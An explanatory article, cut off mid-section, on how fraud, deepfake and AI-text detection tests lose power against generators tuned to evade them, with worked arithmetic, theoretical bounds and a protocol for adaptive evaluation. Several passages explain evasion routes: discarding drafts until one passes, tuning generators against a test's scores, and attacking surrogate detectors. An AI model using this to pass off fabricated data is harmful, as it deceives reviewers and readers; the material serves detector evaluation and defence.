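# How published detection tests hold up against generators adapted to evade them

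## What a detection test tells you and what adaptation changes

A detection test for false data is a rule that computes a number from a dataset, a text or an image and flags the item as suspect when the number crosses a threshold. Publishers run such tests on submitted manuscripts, and systematic reviewers can run them on clinical trials before pooling the results. The item's generator is whatever produced it, which may be a person filling in a table, a script or an AI model. Many tests are published so that others can check and use them, but someone who wants to pass off false data can also read the method and change the generator until its output passes. A generator changed in this way is called adapted, and one whose maker paid no attention to the test is called unadapted. Accuracy measured on unadapted generators may not hold for adapted ones.

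The tests differ in form. Some use simple arithmetic. GRIM, for example, checks whether a reported average is possible given the number of people who answered and the scale they used. Others compare a pattern in the data, such as the last digits of counts, with the pattern that authentic data normally show. Still others are trained detectors, which are machine-learning models that have learned from labelled examples of real and fake material. All of these tests compare a number with a threshold, so the same few measures describe how well they work.

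### Traces of a method

Most statistical tests for fabrication have two steps, which *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Data* (2013) sets out for laboratory counts. The analyst looks for a pattern that genuine data would not ordinarily show, such as last digits that are far from evenly spread, and then uses genuine datasets or simulations to confirm that the pattern is unusual. That study's controls were counts from nine other researchers in the same laboratory, who followed the same or similar protocols, and from three outside laboratories.

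A positive result gives the analyst information about how the numbers were produced. A newspaper column, Il Foglio's *To rid ourselves of corrupt science, we need even more science* (2026), lists several traces: measurements that reappear, rescaled, a few lines further down; distributions typical of a spreadsheet's random number generator; and trial groups that resemble each other more closely than a random draw would make them. Each is a sign of a shortcut, but not of falsity as such. An honest author who mistypes a mean can fail GRIM. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fabricator who invents plausible patients and then calculates the statistics correctly will pass GRIM, SPRITE and Statcheck. SPRITE reconstructs possible datasets from reported summaries, and Statcheck recalculates p-values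 from the test statistics printed beside them. *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (Heathers, 2025) accordingly says that such analysis assesses whether a paper's contents are consistent and is "not designed to 'find fraud'".

A generator that works by a different method may therefore leave nothing for the existing tests to find. The column in Il Foglio makes this claim about generative AI, arguing that a model trained on real data reproduces credible noise, correlations and missing values without taking the old shortcuts. The column reports no experiment, so an experiment on datasets written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, is a better guide. A generative model may also leave traces that no human forger would.

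The strength of a statistical trace as evidence of fabrication depends on what else could have produced it. Data Colada, a blog on research methods in the behavioural sciences, discusses a retracted study by the psychologist Dirk Smeesters in which twelve groups answered multiple-choice questions. The six low-scoring groups were too alike, and so were the six high-scoring ones, to a degree that real data would show about 21 times in 100,000. Gregor Mendel's results in genetics have just as little noise, yet the case against him remains in doubt. The blog attributes the difference to Mendel having a motive for tidy results, which the psychologists lacked. A researcher who hopes for a particular ratio can get nearer to it without inventing data. In a 1941 essay, reprinted in The Longest Now's *J. B. S. Haldane on Statistical Fraud* (2012), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane describes a biologist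 who throws out an awkward family of mice because the cage door had perhaps been loose. The figure of 21 in 100,000 accounts only for chance, not for selective exclusions of this kind.

### Synthetic, fabricated and manipulated data

Synthetic data come from a model or algorithm instead of from measurement. *Synthetic Health Data* notes that no consensus definition exists, but the usual aim is to mirror the statistical properties of real measurements. In an interview published by the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, *Synthetic data created by generative AI poses ethical challenges* (2025), the bioethicist David Resnik says that scientists have used synthetic data for more than 60 years. Legitimate uses include trying out a hypothesis before paying for a field study and sharing records that resemble a patient's without identifying anyone. *A practical guide to the implementation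 of AI in orthopaedic research* adds filling out small subgroups in a dataset.

Whether data are fabricated depends on what somebody claims about them. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2020), under *Research misconduct*, defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification covers manipulating materials, equipment or processes, and changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Manipulated data start from something real that someone has falsified in this way.

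These distinctions limit what any test can establish. The same table of simulated patients is honest or fabricated depending on whether it is labelled "simulation" or "results", so a test on the numbers can at best show where they came from. Manipulation raises another difficulty, because a file with a handful of altered values keeps most of its authentic structure and leaves little for a test of the whole file to detect. Resnik also separates deliberate misuse from accidents in which people mistake synthetic data for real data. Accidental cases are easier to detect because nobody has tried to hide anything.

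### What a flag is worth

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 data files and 2% of them, or 200, are fake. This share is the base rate. It is close to published estimates for research in general. Resnik mentions 1 to 2% for misconduct, and *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025), a thesis on statistical fraud tests in psychology, cites a meta-analysis that put the share of articles with fabricated data at 1.9%.

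The journal's test has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90, meaning that it flags 90% of the fake files, and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05, meaning that it flags 5% of the authentic ones. It therefore flags 180 of the 200 fake files and 490 of the 9,800 authentic ones. Of the 670 flagged files, 27% are fake and 73% are authentic.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag indicates a fake, independent of the base rate. It is the probability that the test flags a fake file divided by the probability that it flags an authentic one, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Before the test, the odds that a file is fake are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies these odds by 18, giving 18 to 49, which is the same 27% probability.

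The same flag implies a different probability of fabrication when the base rate changes. Mo and colleagues cite an audit by editors of the journal *Anaesthesia*, who examined individual participant data from 153 submitted trials and found fabricated data in 26% of them. At that base rate, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 would mean a probability of about 86%. An auditor who reports only the test's accuracy leaves out the base rate, which readers also need to interpret a flag.

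TPR and FPR both depend on the threshold. A stricter threshold flags fewer authentic items but misses more fakes. To compare tests without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen authentic item. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for guessing. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, it does not show how often the test flags authentic items at the threshold in use.

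A likelihood ratio near 1 means that the result barely changes the odds, and some tests in use have ratios close to that. Crone compared psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data with similar papers from the same journals and years. Of the reported means that GRIM could check, 98.0% passed in the retracted papers and 98.5% in the controls. A failed mean was about 1.3 times as likely in a retracted paper, and a passed mean was almost equally likely in either group. Crone had to estimate many of the group sizes, which weakens GRIM, so the test may work better when papers report their numbers fully.

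### What adaptation does to the numbers

If every forger in the example adapts and the TPR falls to 0.05, the test flags 10 of the 200 fakes and, as before, 490 authentic files. Of the 500 flagged files, 2% are fake, which is the same as the base rate. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, so a flagged file is no more likely to be fake than a file drawn at random.

After adaptation, a pass tells you no more about whether a file is fake than a flag does. Before adaptation, 9,330 files passed and 20 of them were fake, so a pass lowered the probability of fakery from 2% to about 0.2%. Afterwards, 9,500 files passed and 190 of them were fake, so the probability stayed at 2%. This matters to people who use tests to clear files, because large numbers of files still pass and nothing in the output shows that a pass no longer makes fakery less likely.

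Intermediate cases follow from the same arithmetic, with the base rate at 2% and the FPR at 0.05 throughout:

| Forgers | TPR | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Flagged file is fake | Passed file is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None has adapted | 0.90 | 18 | 27% | 0.2% |
| Half have adapted | 0.475 | 9.5 | 16% | 1.1% |
| All have adapted | 0.05 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| All have adapted further | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.4% | 2.1% |

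In the bottom row, fakes are flagged less often than authentic files, so a flag has become weak evidence that a file is authentic. Crone found a similar pattern with Statcheck. Among papers the software could read, 17.6% of the retracted ones contained an error that changed whether a result counted as significant, compared with 25.1% of the controls. Crone suggests that fraudsters may take extra care to avoid suspicion. However, only six of the 34 retracted papers had such an error, so the gap could be due to chance.

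Adaptation also distorts estimates of the share of files that are fake. An auditor who assumes a TPR of 0.90 can estimate this share by subtracting the FPR from the share of files flagged and dividing by the difference between TPR and FPR. Before adaptation, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%, which is correct. After full adaptation, the share flagged falls to 0.05 and the estimate falls to zero, although the 200 fakes remain. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses several detectors to estimate how much web text is machine-made and has a similar problem, because within a small category of pages, a change in a detector's performance looks the same as a change in the amount of AI text. Its statistical model also requires, as is standard in such models, that TPR exceed FPR for every detector, which is no longer true after full adaptation.

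### Levels of adversary

How far the TPR falls depends on what the adversary can obtain. Research on attacks against machine learning has long classified adversaries on this basis. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) distinguished perfect from limited knowledge of the classifier under attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the adversary knows everything about the system, black-box when the adversary knows little or nothing but may be able to submit queries, and gray-box when the adversary's knowledge is in between. A finer scale is useful for tests on data.

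At the lowest level of adaptation, the forger ignores the test. The published true positive rate (TPR) then applies, provided the generator resembles those used to measure it.

A forger who has read a description of the test knows which regularities to avoid. Haldane's essay describes such a forger, a young biologist who has seen letters in *Nature* hinting at faked results and asks a corrupt mathematician for advice. The mathematician offers three orders of faking, each meant to pass a stronger test. In the first, the totals differ from their expected values by a believable amount. In the second, the differences are also believable within each family, and in the third, they vary among themselves as they would by chance. Haldane thought that a human being "finds it very hard to imitate the disorder of nature", and the higher orders took a great deal of calculation. In a comment printed below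 the essay on The Longest Now, the mathematician T. W. Körner observed that computers had eliminated this work and that the cheaters had won, at least where nobody was likely to repeat the experiment.

A forger who can run the test can evade it without understanding it, by discarding every file that fails. With a TPR of 0.90, one fake in ten passes, so about ten attempts yield a file that passes. If the examiner then uses the same test, its TPR on the files this forger submits is zero. Honest authors also have good reason to run Statcheck, a free software package, on their own manuscripts. Crone remarks that if authors had done so before publication, the rate of misreporting would mislead an investigator.

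An adversary who discards outputs that fail the test needs only the detector's verdict. One who also sees the score can use it to train the generator, adjusting it step by step to make its output look less suspect, until little of it needs to be discarded. According to NIST, a query may return confidence scores as well as plain labels.

An adversary who has a test's internals, meaning its formula or trained parameters, can work out how a change to the data will move the score. NIST acknowledges that this access is a very strong assumption, but makes it to learn how a system performs in the worst case. For an arithmetic test such as GRIM, the assumption is not strong, because anyone who has read the published description has the internals. Reading about a trained detector does not necessarily reveal its internals, since a developer can describe the design and withhold the parameters. Part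 of the argument for keeping tests secret relies on this.

Some adversaries cannot tune against the real test, so they build a surrogate detector and tune against that. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018) describes the procedure in image forensics. The attacker trains a version of the detector on other data, defeats it, and hopes the result also works against the analyst's detector. How well it does is called transfer. This adversary is at a disadvantage to one who knows the real detector's internals, but needs no one's permission to build a surrogate. Limited access to the real test helps. In the 2014 study's example of a spam filter, an attacker can open an email account behind the filter and use its verdicts to train the surrogate.

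An auditor rarely knows which of these people prepared the file, but does know how available the test is. If the test is a free public tool, it is prudent to assume that the forger could at least have run it.

### Drift without an adversary

A test can also lose power when nobody is trying to beat it, because generators improve anyway. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) at the Alan Turing Institute measured this in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*. They trained a video detector on one version of DeepSpeak, a dataset of authentic and deepfake webcam recordings, and tested it on a later version whose fakes came from different engines, which they estimated to be about six months newer. On the earlier version, the detector flagged 98.7% of the fakes and 2.7% of the authentic videos. On the later version, it flagged 64.2% and 4.2%. Its likelihood ratio fell from about 37 to about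 15, so at a base rate of 2%, the probability that a flagged video is fake would fall from 43% to 24%. The AUROC fell only from 99.7% to 90.2%, which would make the loss look mild on its own. Some of the loss reflects the novelty of the fakes more than their quality, since the later version includes videos animated from a single still image, a technique absent from the earlier one.

Authentic data change too. When Richings and colleagues reversed the experiment, the detector trained on the later version still caught 97.8% of the older fakes but flagged 24% of the older authentic videos. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that as human writing changed over the years, text detectors trained on labelled examples mistook more of it for AI output. In such cases the FPR rises, which harms honest people.

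Field evidence usually mixes the effects of changing generators with those of deliberate evasion. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested detectors on images from posts on X, with labels taken largely from Community Notes, the platform's crowd-sourced fact-checks. Specialised detectors and general vision-language models both did worse over time at telling synthetic images from authentic ones. Better image models could explain the whole decline, but some users may have chosen or altered images to evade detection, and the two effects can't be separated in these data. The sample also omits images that no user challenged, so the true TPR may be lower than the measured rate.

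Drift and deliberate adaptation need different remedies. Drift weakens any test that relies on traces that newer generators happen to have lost, and updating the test with examples from those generators can restore much of its power. Deliberate adaptation is aimed at a particular test. It can defeat that test completely while leaving a held-out test, one that played no part in the tuning, almost unaffected, and it can begin again after every update. In a three-year evaluation of malware detectors, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that keeping a detector current and hardening it against evasion were largely separate problems, and that none of the earlier strategies it examined improved both.

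## How much reliability adaptation can remove in theory

A forger can get a file past a test by discarding drafts until one passes, or by changing the generator so that its ordinary output passes. Discarding drafts takes more effort as the test gets stronger. Changing the generator takes effort at first, but very little for each file after that.

### Filtering drafts

A draft passes with probability 1 − TPR, so filtering takes an average of 1 / (1 − TPR) drafts for each file that passes. That is 10 drafts at a TPR of 0.90 and 100 at a TPR of 0.99. Having to produce 100 drafts is a serious obstacle for someone who invents entries by hand, but a script can write that many drafts of a table in seconds.

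Evading several tests together can take far more drafts than evading one. If five tests each catch 90% of fakes and their results are independent, only one draft in 100,000 passes all five. However, tests that respond to the same trace mostly flag the same drafts, and if all five always agreed, a forger would need about ten drafts, the same as for a single test. The number also falls when each test applies to a separate part of the file. A forger who can redraw one column without disturbing the others needs about ten attempts for each of five columns, or 50 in all.

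Filtering leaves the generator unchanged. The files that pass are still its ordinary output, so a held-out test that is independent of the filter catches as large a share of them as it does of the unfiltered files. If no file ever passes, the forger has to change the generator itself.

### Tests as training objectives

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, showed how to use a test to improve a generator. Their method trains two neural networks together. The generator turns random numbers into items such as images. The discriminator takes an item and outputs the probability D that it came from the real data, so with a threshold added it is a detection test. Training alternates between two steps. In one, the discriminator's parameters change so that it separates real items from generated ones more accurately. In the other, the generator's parameters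 change so that the discriminator rates its output as more probably real. In symbols, the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises

V = E[log D(real item)] + E[log(1 − D(generated item))],

where E stands for an average. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

Training relies on the discriminator's score, which changes smoothly with the item. Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani (2015), in *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization*, point out that a generator followed by a discriminator is one larger network. Back-propagation, the standard training algorithm, can therefore calculate how each of the generator's parameters affects the score and adjust them all in the direction that helps the generator. Most of the computation happens before the generator produces its first usable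 file. Dziugaite and colleagues report that Goodfellow's method took about 7.5 hours to train on a collection of handwritten digits, using one graphics card of the time. If training succeeds, the time spent on it per file approaches zero as the number of files grows.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that, under ideal conditions, the generator ends up reproducing the real distribution exactly. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p / (p + g), where p is the item's probability under the real distribution and g is its probability under the generator's. Against that discriminator, the generator's objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are equal. The textbook *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes minimizing this objective as reducing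 how distinguishable the real and generated distributions are. At the minimum, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every item, which is no better than guessing. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best form at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that practical networks have no such guarantee.

Unlike this discriminator, a published test stays the same while the forger tunes against it. Dziugaite and colleagues studied a similar case. They replaced the discriminator with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution, based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015), which independently proposed the same idea, explains MMD as a comparison of statistics between two datasets. The simplest version compares only their means, and other versions add further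 features of the distributions. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are, allows the test to compare a very large number of features at once. Squared MMD is the average similarity between two real items, plus the average similarity between two generated items, minus twice the average similarity between a real item and a generated one. Training lowers this number until the test no longer rejects the generated data.

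With the Gaussian kernel that Dziugaite and colleagues used, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a generator that reached zero would defeat every other test as well. Their generator did not reach zero. After a million training steps on handwritten digits, its output still had many visible artifacts that real digits lack. Yet it beat Goodfellow's method, 315 to 225, on a common measure of fit to held-out real digits. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that the measure favoured their generator because it relies on the same kind of estimate as the training objective. A held-out test gives independent information only if it measures something different from the test used for tuning, and here visual inspection did that better than the numerical score.

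Later researchers moved away from the fixed test. The 2024 survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* reports that generators trained on a fixed MMD are not known for good results, and that *MMD GAN* (2017) improved on them by reintroducing an adversary that learns the kernel during training. In *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016), Sutherland, Tung and colleagues chose the kernel to maximize the test's power against the generator's output. A generator tuned to pass one fixed test can therefore still differ from the real data in many other ways.

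Tuning a generator to evade a test can even add a new difference between its output and real data. Goodfellow and colleagues warn against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator, because the generator may then collapse, turning many different random inputs into the same output. Tuning a generator heavily against a fixed public test carries a similar risk, and a second test that measures variety could detect the lack of it.

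### The total variation bound

The distributions of authentic and fake data set a limit on every test, whatever its design. At a given threshold, a test flags some set S of possible files. Its TPR is the probability that a fake file falls in S, and its FPR is the probability that an authentic file does. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one set of files, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Since S is one such set,

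TPR − FPR ≤ TV.

A test can have a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 only if the TV is at least 0.85. If adaptation brings the TV down to 0.10, no test with an FPR of 0.05 can have a TPR above 0.15. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then at most 3, and if 2% of files are fake, a flagged file has at most a 6% probability of being fake.

A bound on the AUROC follows. The AUROC equals the area under the curve that plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. The inequality keeps this curve at or below FPR + TV, and the TPR cannot exceed 1. For FPRs from 0 to 1 − TV, the area under this ceiling is (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV). For the remaining FPRs it is TV. Adding the two gives

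AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

which is the result that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived for AI-written text. With a TV below 0.2, even the best detector has an AUROC below 0.7. Sadasivan and colleagues also consider a plagiarism checker that must catch 90% of AI text while flagging only 1% of human text. It needs a TV of at least 0.89, so the two kinds of text may overlap by no more than 11%.

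An actual examiner may not reach the bound. The best possible test compares an item's probability under the fake distribution with its probability under the authentic one, and an examiner who faces an unknown generator has to estimate the probability under the fake distribution. The total variation distance also depends on what the forger has to submit. Two sources may produce almost identical summary tables but very different raw files, so the distance may be larger for an examiner who obtains more material.

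Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better language models come closer to human text, and conclude that detection will become harder. The theorem does not establish that assumption, and their evidence for it is modest. In one experiment, they trained small networks on artificial three-word sequences for which they could calculate the TV exactly, and it fell as the networks grew. In the other, they compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. There are too many possible texts to estimate the full TV, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. This estimate fell as model size increased. However, merging words into groups can hide differences but not create them, so the full TV may have stayed much larger than the estimate. A forger can also reduce the TV deliberately, for example by training a model to imitate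 a particular set of writers, and the theorem covers that case too.

### What larger samples restore

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, observes that the bound for a single item leaves out the possibility of collecting many. This is the main point of the reply by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). Their example is a social media account that may be a bot. A single post may reveal little, but an examiner can collect hundreds. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the total variation (TV) distance between human-written and machine-generated collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample.

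Suppose authentic and fake measurements are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, but the fake mean is 0.25 standard deviations higher than the authentic mean. Averaging n independent values divides the standard deviation by √n, so the gap grows to 0.25√n standard deviations of the average. The TV is 2Φ(gap/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 100 values, the gap is 2.5 and the TV is 0.79.

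| Values examined | TV | Bound on AUROC | AUROC of the best test | Its TPR at an FPR of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

A flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 when it is based on one value, which makes it almost worthless, and about 16 when it is based on 100 values, which is close to the ratio of the test in the journal example.

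In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. The theory also predicts a rise, but if the classifier's scores were roughly normally distributed, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The classifier for pairs was trained separately, which may explain part of the difference.

The reply fails when the forger has removed the difference that the test measures. Chakraborty and colleagues concede that detection is impossible when the two distributions are identical, but argue that this will rarely happen with human language because people write in varied ways. A particular test can fail even while the distributions still differ. If the forger in the example lowers every value by 0.25 standard deviations, a test on the mean flags fakes exactly as often as authentic data, whether it has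 100 values or a million. The files may still differ in other ways, but only a test that measures one of those differences can use the extra data. If the forger only halves the gap, to 0.125, the examiner needs 400 values to reach the TV that 100 gave before.

The examiner often cannot get more data. A student hands in one essay, and a completed trial has a fixed number of patients. A file may also mix authentic and false entries. If only a tenth of the entries are false, and they are scattered at random, the TV for a single entry is a tenth of what it would be if every entry were false. By the 1/TV² rule, the examiner then needs about 100 times as many entries.

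Dependence between samples also weakens the reply. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to passages with groups of related sentences and find that the number of samples required rises with the strength of the dependence. The rise can be large. Suppose the 100 measurements come from one laboratory batch, so that any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, in both authentic and fake data. They carry only as much information about the mean as nine independent values, and the TV falls from 0.79 to about 0.30. More values from the same batch cannot raise it above 0.31, so the examiner would need values from other batches.

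### The source identification game

The TV bound gives the best performance a test can achieve against a particular generator, but does not show how much a forger must change to defeat the test. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, answer this with a game between a defender, who examines data, and an attacker, who alters them. One motivating case is image forensics, where an analyst wants to know which device produced a picture.

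The game has two sources of values, one authentic and one false, and each value is an independent draw. The attacker receives a sequence of n values from the false source and may alter it. The defender then examines the sequence and decides whether it came from the authentic source. Both players know the two distributions and the rules, and each chooses a strategy without seeing the other's choice.

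The defender tries to minimise the probability of accepting an altered sequence, while keeping the FPR below a limit that shrinks exponentially as the sequence grows. The attacker tries to maximise that probability, while keeping the average change per value below a distortion limit. This limit represents whatever the attacker wants to preserve, such as the appearance of an image.

The defender has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the attacker does. The defender counts how often each value occurs in the sequence and accepts the sequence if the Kullback–Leibler divergence of these frequencies from the authentic ones is below a threshold. This divergence determines how fast the probability of seeing such frequencies in authentic data shrinks as the sequence grows. The rule is best because it accepts as little as the FPR limit allows, and any stricter rule would reject authentic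 data too often. The attacker can work out the rule in advance, so publishing it does not hurt the defender in this game. The attacker's best response is to use the permitted changes to bring the frequencies as close as possible to the authentic ones.

The outcome for long sequences depends on the earth mover distance between the two distributions, which is the least average distortion needed to turn one into the other. If this distance exceeds the distortion limit, the defender can make both error rates fall exponentially toward zero as the sequence grows. Otherwise, the attacker can match the authentic frequencies, and no amount of data lets the defender separate the sources reliably. Barni and Tondi call this distance the security margin.

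Suppose that entries are either "yes" or "no", that 70% of authentic entries are "yes" compared with 50% of the forger's, and that every changed entry counts equally toward the forger's limit. The security margin is the difference between the shares, 0.2. In a file of 1,000 entries, the forger has to turn 200 of the 500 "no" entries into "yes", which is one in five of all entries. A forger who may change only one in ten can reach only 60%, which a defender with 1,000 entries can easily tell from 70%. The TV between the two sources is also 0.2. The two distances are always the same when every change counts equally, so the TV is then the smallest share of entries that a forger must change to match the authentic frequencies.

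The attacker's changes have to be deliberate. Barni and Tondi point out that random errors of the same size would not help. If random errors reversed one entry in five, the file would still be about half "yes", because about as many entries would change in each direction. A test can therefore withstand many random errors and still fail against a smaller number of deliberate changes.

For measurements, Barni and Tondi give a formula for the security margin based on squared changes. When both sources are normally distributed, the margin is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. In the earlier example, where the means are 0.25 standard deviations apart, the margin is 0.0625, and the attacker reaches it by moving every value by 0.25 standard deviations. If the means are equal but the fake data have only 80% of the authentic spread,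 the margin is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.2 standard deviations. A fabricator whose numbers vary too little can therefore pass a test of spread by changing them only slightly.

The margin, the point at which detection becomes impossible, stays the same when the players know the authentic source only from samples, provided that the amount of sample data grows in proportion to the data under examination. The defender's errors then shrink more slowly. In another version of the game, the attacker can also corrupt the defender's samples. In *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) let the attacker also alter authentic sequences to cause false alarms, and let both players randomise. They found an attack that is optimal against every defence their model allows, without requiring the attacker to know the two sources.

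The distortion limit is easiest to interpret for manipulated data, where there is an original to preserve. Someone who invents a whole file has no original and is constrained mainly by the false claim the file is meant to support. If the forger in the yes-or-no example needs a share of 50% for the paper's conclusion, a share of 70% would no longer support that conclusion. Tests of features that the claim depends on are therefore harder to evade than tests of incidental features such as last digits. They are also riskier for honest authors, because a real but surprising result fails them too.

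### Relations between variables

All these results about the game assume that the defender sees only how often each value occurs. That is enough for independent draws of a single variable, because their order carries no information. But most datasets have several columns, and forgers often get the relations between columns wrong.

Suppose a file records whether each patient has each of two conditions. In authentic data, half the patients have each condition, and the two answers agree in 80% of rows. If a forger fills in each column independently, also with half "yes", the answers agree in only 50% of rows. The security margin is zero if the defender tests each column separately, because each has the right share of "yes" answers. If the defender instead treats each pair of answers as one value with four possible forms, the margin is 0.3, so the forger would have to alter three rows in ten.

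Tondi and colleagues call the restriction to simple frequencies a simplifying assumption and say that their results extend easily to higher-order statistics, which include such combinations. The amount of data required grows very fast, however, even though the mathematics may extend easily. Twenty yes-or-no columns have more than a million possible combinations, and a file of 10,000 rows can contain at most 10,000 of them. The defender's threshold includes a correction proportional to the number of possible values, and in a file this size the correction would exceed any useful threshold. The theorem then gives neither a working test nor an estimate of how many rows a forger must change. The forger cannot count a million frequencies either, and has to rely on a model that learns the relations from real records.

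## How to measure a test against an adapted generator

A published TPR is usually measured on unadapted fakes, and theory gives only bounds on how far adaptation can lower it. To find out how much a particular test's TPR drops, a defender has to adapt a generator to that test and measure again. Doing this in the following order keeps the results comparable.

1. Fix the test and the FPR it may have before making any fakes.
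2. Set the threshold on authentic data from the population where the test will be used.
3. Measure the TPR on unadapted fakes.
4. Write down what the adversary can learn about the test, and how many attempts and how much computing time they have.
5. Adapt the generator within those limits.
6. Measure the TPR on the adapted fakes, both for the public test and for held-out tests.
7. Set aside the adapted fakes that no longer serve the forger's purpose, and recalculate.
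8. Report every TPR at the fixed FPR, with an interval.

### Setting the threshold

The false positive rate has to be low because fakes are rare. If 2% of files are fake and a test catches all of them, lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% raises the share of flagged files that are fake from 29% to 67%.

A threshold this strict requires many authentic files. With 100 files, a 1% threshold is the score of the most suspect one, so one unusual file can set it. If the threshold were set repeatedly, each time with another 100 files from the same population, the true FPR would be between 0.03% and 3.6% in 95% of cases. With a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 3.6% instead of 1% lowers the probability that a flagged file is fake from 65% to 34%. With 10,000 authentic files, about 100 score above the threshold, and the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. These ranges assume independent files, so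 a hundred tables from one laboratory would give a less reliable threshold than a hundred from different laboratories.

A test can have a high AUROC and still catch no fakes at a low FPR. Suppose 10% of authentic files score as more suspect than every fake, and the rest score as less suspect than any fake. A randomly chosen fake then outranks a randomly chosen authentic file nine times in ten, so the AUROC is 0.90. But at an FPR of 1%, the threshold falls among the 10% of authentic files that outrank every fake, so the test catches no fakes. Adaptation can produce this pattern because a forger only needs to bring a fake's score below the threshold and gains nothing by lowering it further. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) tuned a paraphrasing model against text detectors and found that one detector still had an AUROC of 0.69 when its TPR at an FPR of 1% was only 0.002.

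### Access, budget and purpose

The result depends on how many attempts the adversary gets. If a test catches 90% of drafts and forgers keep trying until one passes, 65% of them will succeed within ten drafts and more than 99% within 50. An evaluation should therefore state the number of drafts and queries allowed, and whether the adversary sees verdicts, scores or the test's internals.

Held-out tests help show whether the generator has lost only the trace that the public test measures or has become more like authentic data in general. The defender should choose these tests in advance and should not use their results to tune the generator. Someone who adapts 20 generators and reports the one that does best against a held-out test has used that test to select the generator, so the test is no longer held out.

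An adapted fake is a threat only if the forger can still use it. A fabricated trial, for example, must still show the claimed treatment effect. Suppose a test flags 60 of 300 adapted fakes, a TPR of 0.20. If only 100 of the 300 still show the effect, and the test flags 55 of those, its TPR on usable fakes is 0.55. The other 45 usable fakes pass, so the forger needs about seven drafts for each success. The defender should define a usable fake before seeing which ones pass, because they may otherwise be tempted to dismiss the successful ones as unusable.

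The results of an invented evaluation might look like this, with 300 usable fakes in each row and an FPR of 0.01 for both tests:

| Test | Fakes | Flagged | TPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Unadapted | 270 | 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Public | Adapted | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Held-out | Unadapted | 240 | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Held-out | Adapted | 150 | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

The public test caught none of the 300 adapted fakes, but its TPR could still be as high as about 1%. When a test catches none of n fakes, the 95% upper limit on its TPR is roughly 3/n, so testing only 30 fakes would have left a limit of about 10%. The public test's FPR is 1%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is at most about 1, which means a flag is essentially no evidence that an item came from this generator. A flag from the held-out test still has a likelihood ratio of 50.

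The intervals account for random variation in which fakes the generator produced, but not for the possibility that a more skilled adversary would have adapted the generator better.

### How adaptive evaluation became standard

Researchers learned to evaluate detectors in this way from a series of failures in image recognition. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, for instance as an aeroplane when it shows a truck. By 2017, several groups had given up on making classifiers label such images correctly and were trying to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against three adversaries. The first did not know that the detector existed, the second knew how it had been trained but did not have the trained detector, and the third knew everything about it.

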